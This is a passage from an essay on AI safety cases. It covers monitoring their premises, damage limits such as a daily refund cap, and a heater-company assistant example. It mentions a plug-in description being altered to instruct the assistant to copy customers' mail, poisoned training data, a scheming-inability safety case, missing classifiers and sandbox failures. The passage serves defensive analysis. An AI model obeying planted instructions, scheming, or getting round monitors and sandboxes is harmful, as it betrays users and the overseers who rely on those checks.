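| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Anthropic gets credible evidence that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |

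This approach lets a developer notice a failed premise without knowing which attack will exploit it. The heater company could save a copy of the plug-in's description and have a program compare it with the current one every morning. The company would review any change, whether the plug-in's owner had added a useful feature or an instruction to copy customers' mail.

Premises with numbers are the easiest to monitor because Anthropic can look up a test score or the amount of training. Other premises can be monitored only if somebody notices the evidence. Anthropic's January hacking-test incident happened before the report came out, but nobody could consider its implications for the premise about audits until staff found the transcripts in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next report raised its rating for this kind of risk from very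 low to low.

The developer also has to act when a premise fails. The cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues examine claims that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day, and that the developer will take the model offline within a day if the main safety claim becomes false. Both claims have obvious weaknesses. Victims may keep serious attacks secret, and developers may hesitate to shut a model down because they lose money when they do.

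Some of a safety case's premises are likely to become false through ordinary model development. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers are working to give models many of the abilities that would undermine such a case, because those abilities also make the models more useful. It recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

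A list of premises can also be incomplete, because someone has to think of each premise before it can be checked. Anthropic might have discovered much sooner that classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms if it had written down and checked the premise that they were running everywhere outsiders could use the model.

### Limits that apply to unlisted pathways

To prove its list was complete, the heater company would need to know everything that could reach the assistant, now and in the future, and it doesn't control most of this. Customers can write whatever they like, the plug-in's owner can change the plug-in, and attackers have a reason to look for whatever the company left out. A proof could cover a fixed set of inputs and tools, but it would stop applying once somebody connected a new one.

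A company can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how the attack would start or estimating how likely each possible cause is. Suppose the payment software refuses to pay more than $1,000 a day in refunds unless a manager approves. Over 250 working days, the assistant can't lose more than $250,000 in unapproved refunds, whether the cause is a poisoned training ticket, a planted email or a technique that nobody has invented yet.

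Unless there is a limit on how much damage a failure could do, even a very low estimated chance of an unseen failure is only modestly reassuring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in tests could do unlimited damage.

A limit covers only the harm it was designed for. The refund limit wouldn't stop the assistant from telling a customer that a dangerous heater is safe, or from leaking the price list, and a single leak would do all the damage. The company therefore still needs a list of harmful actions, which a method such as STPA can help it write. That list should be shorter and more stable than a list of attacks, because many different attacks have to end in the same few actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund.

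Limits can also fail, as OpenAI's sandboxes did, but a limit is easier to test than a model's response to every possible message. The heater company can list every account and program with access to the payment software, try to pay out $1,001 from each one, and repeat the test whenever somebody adds another.
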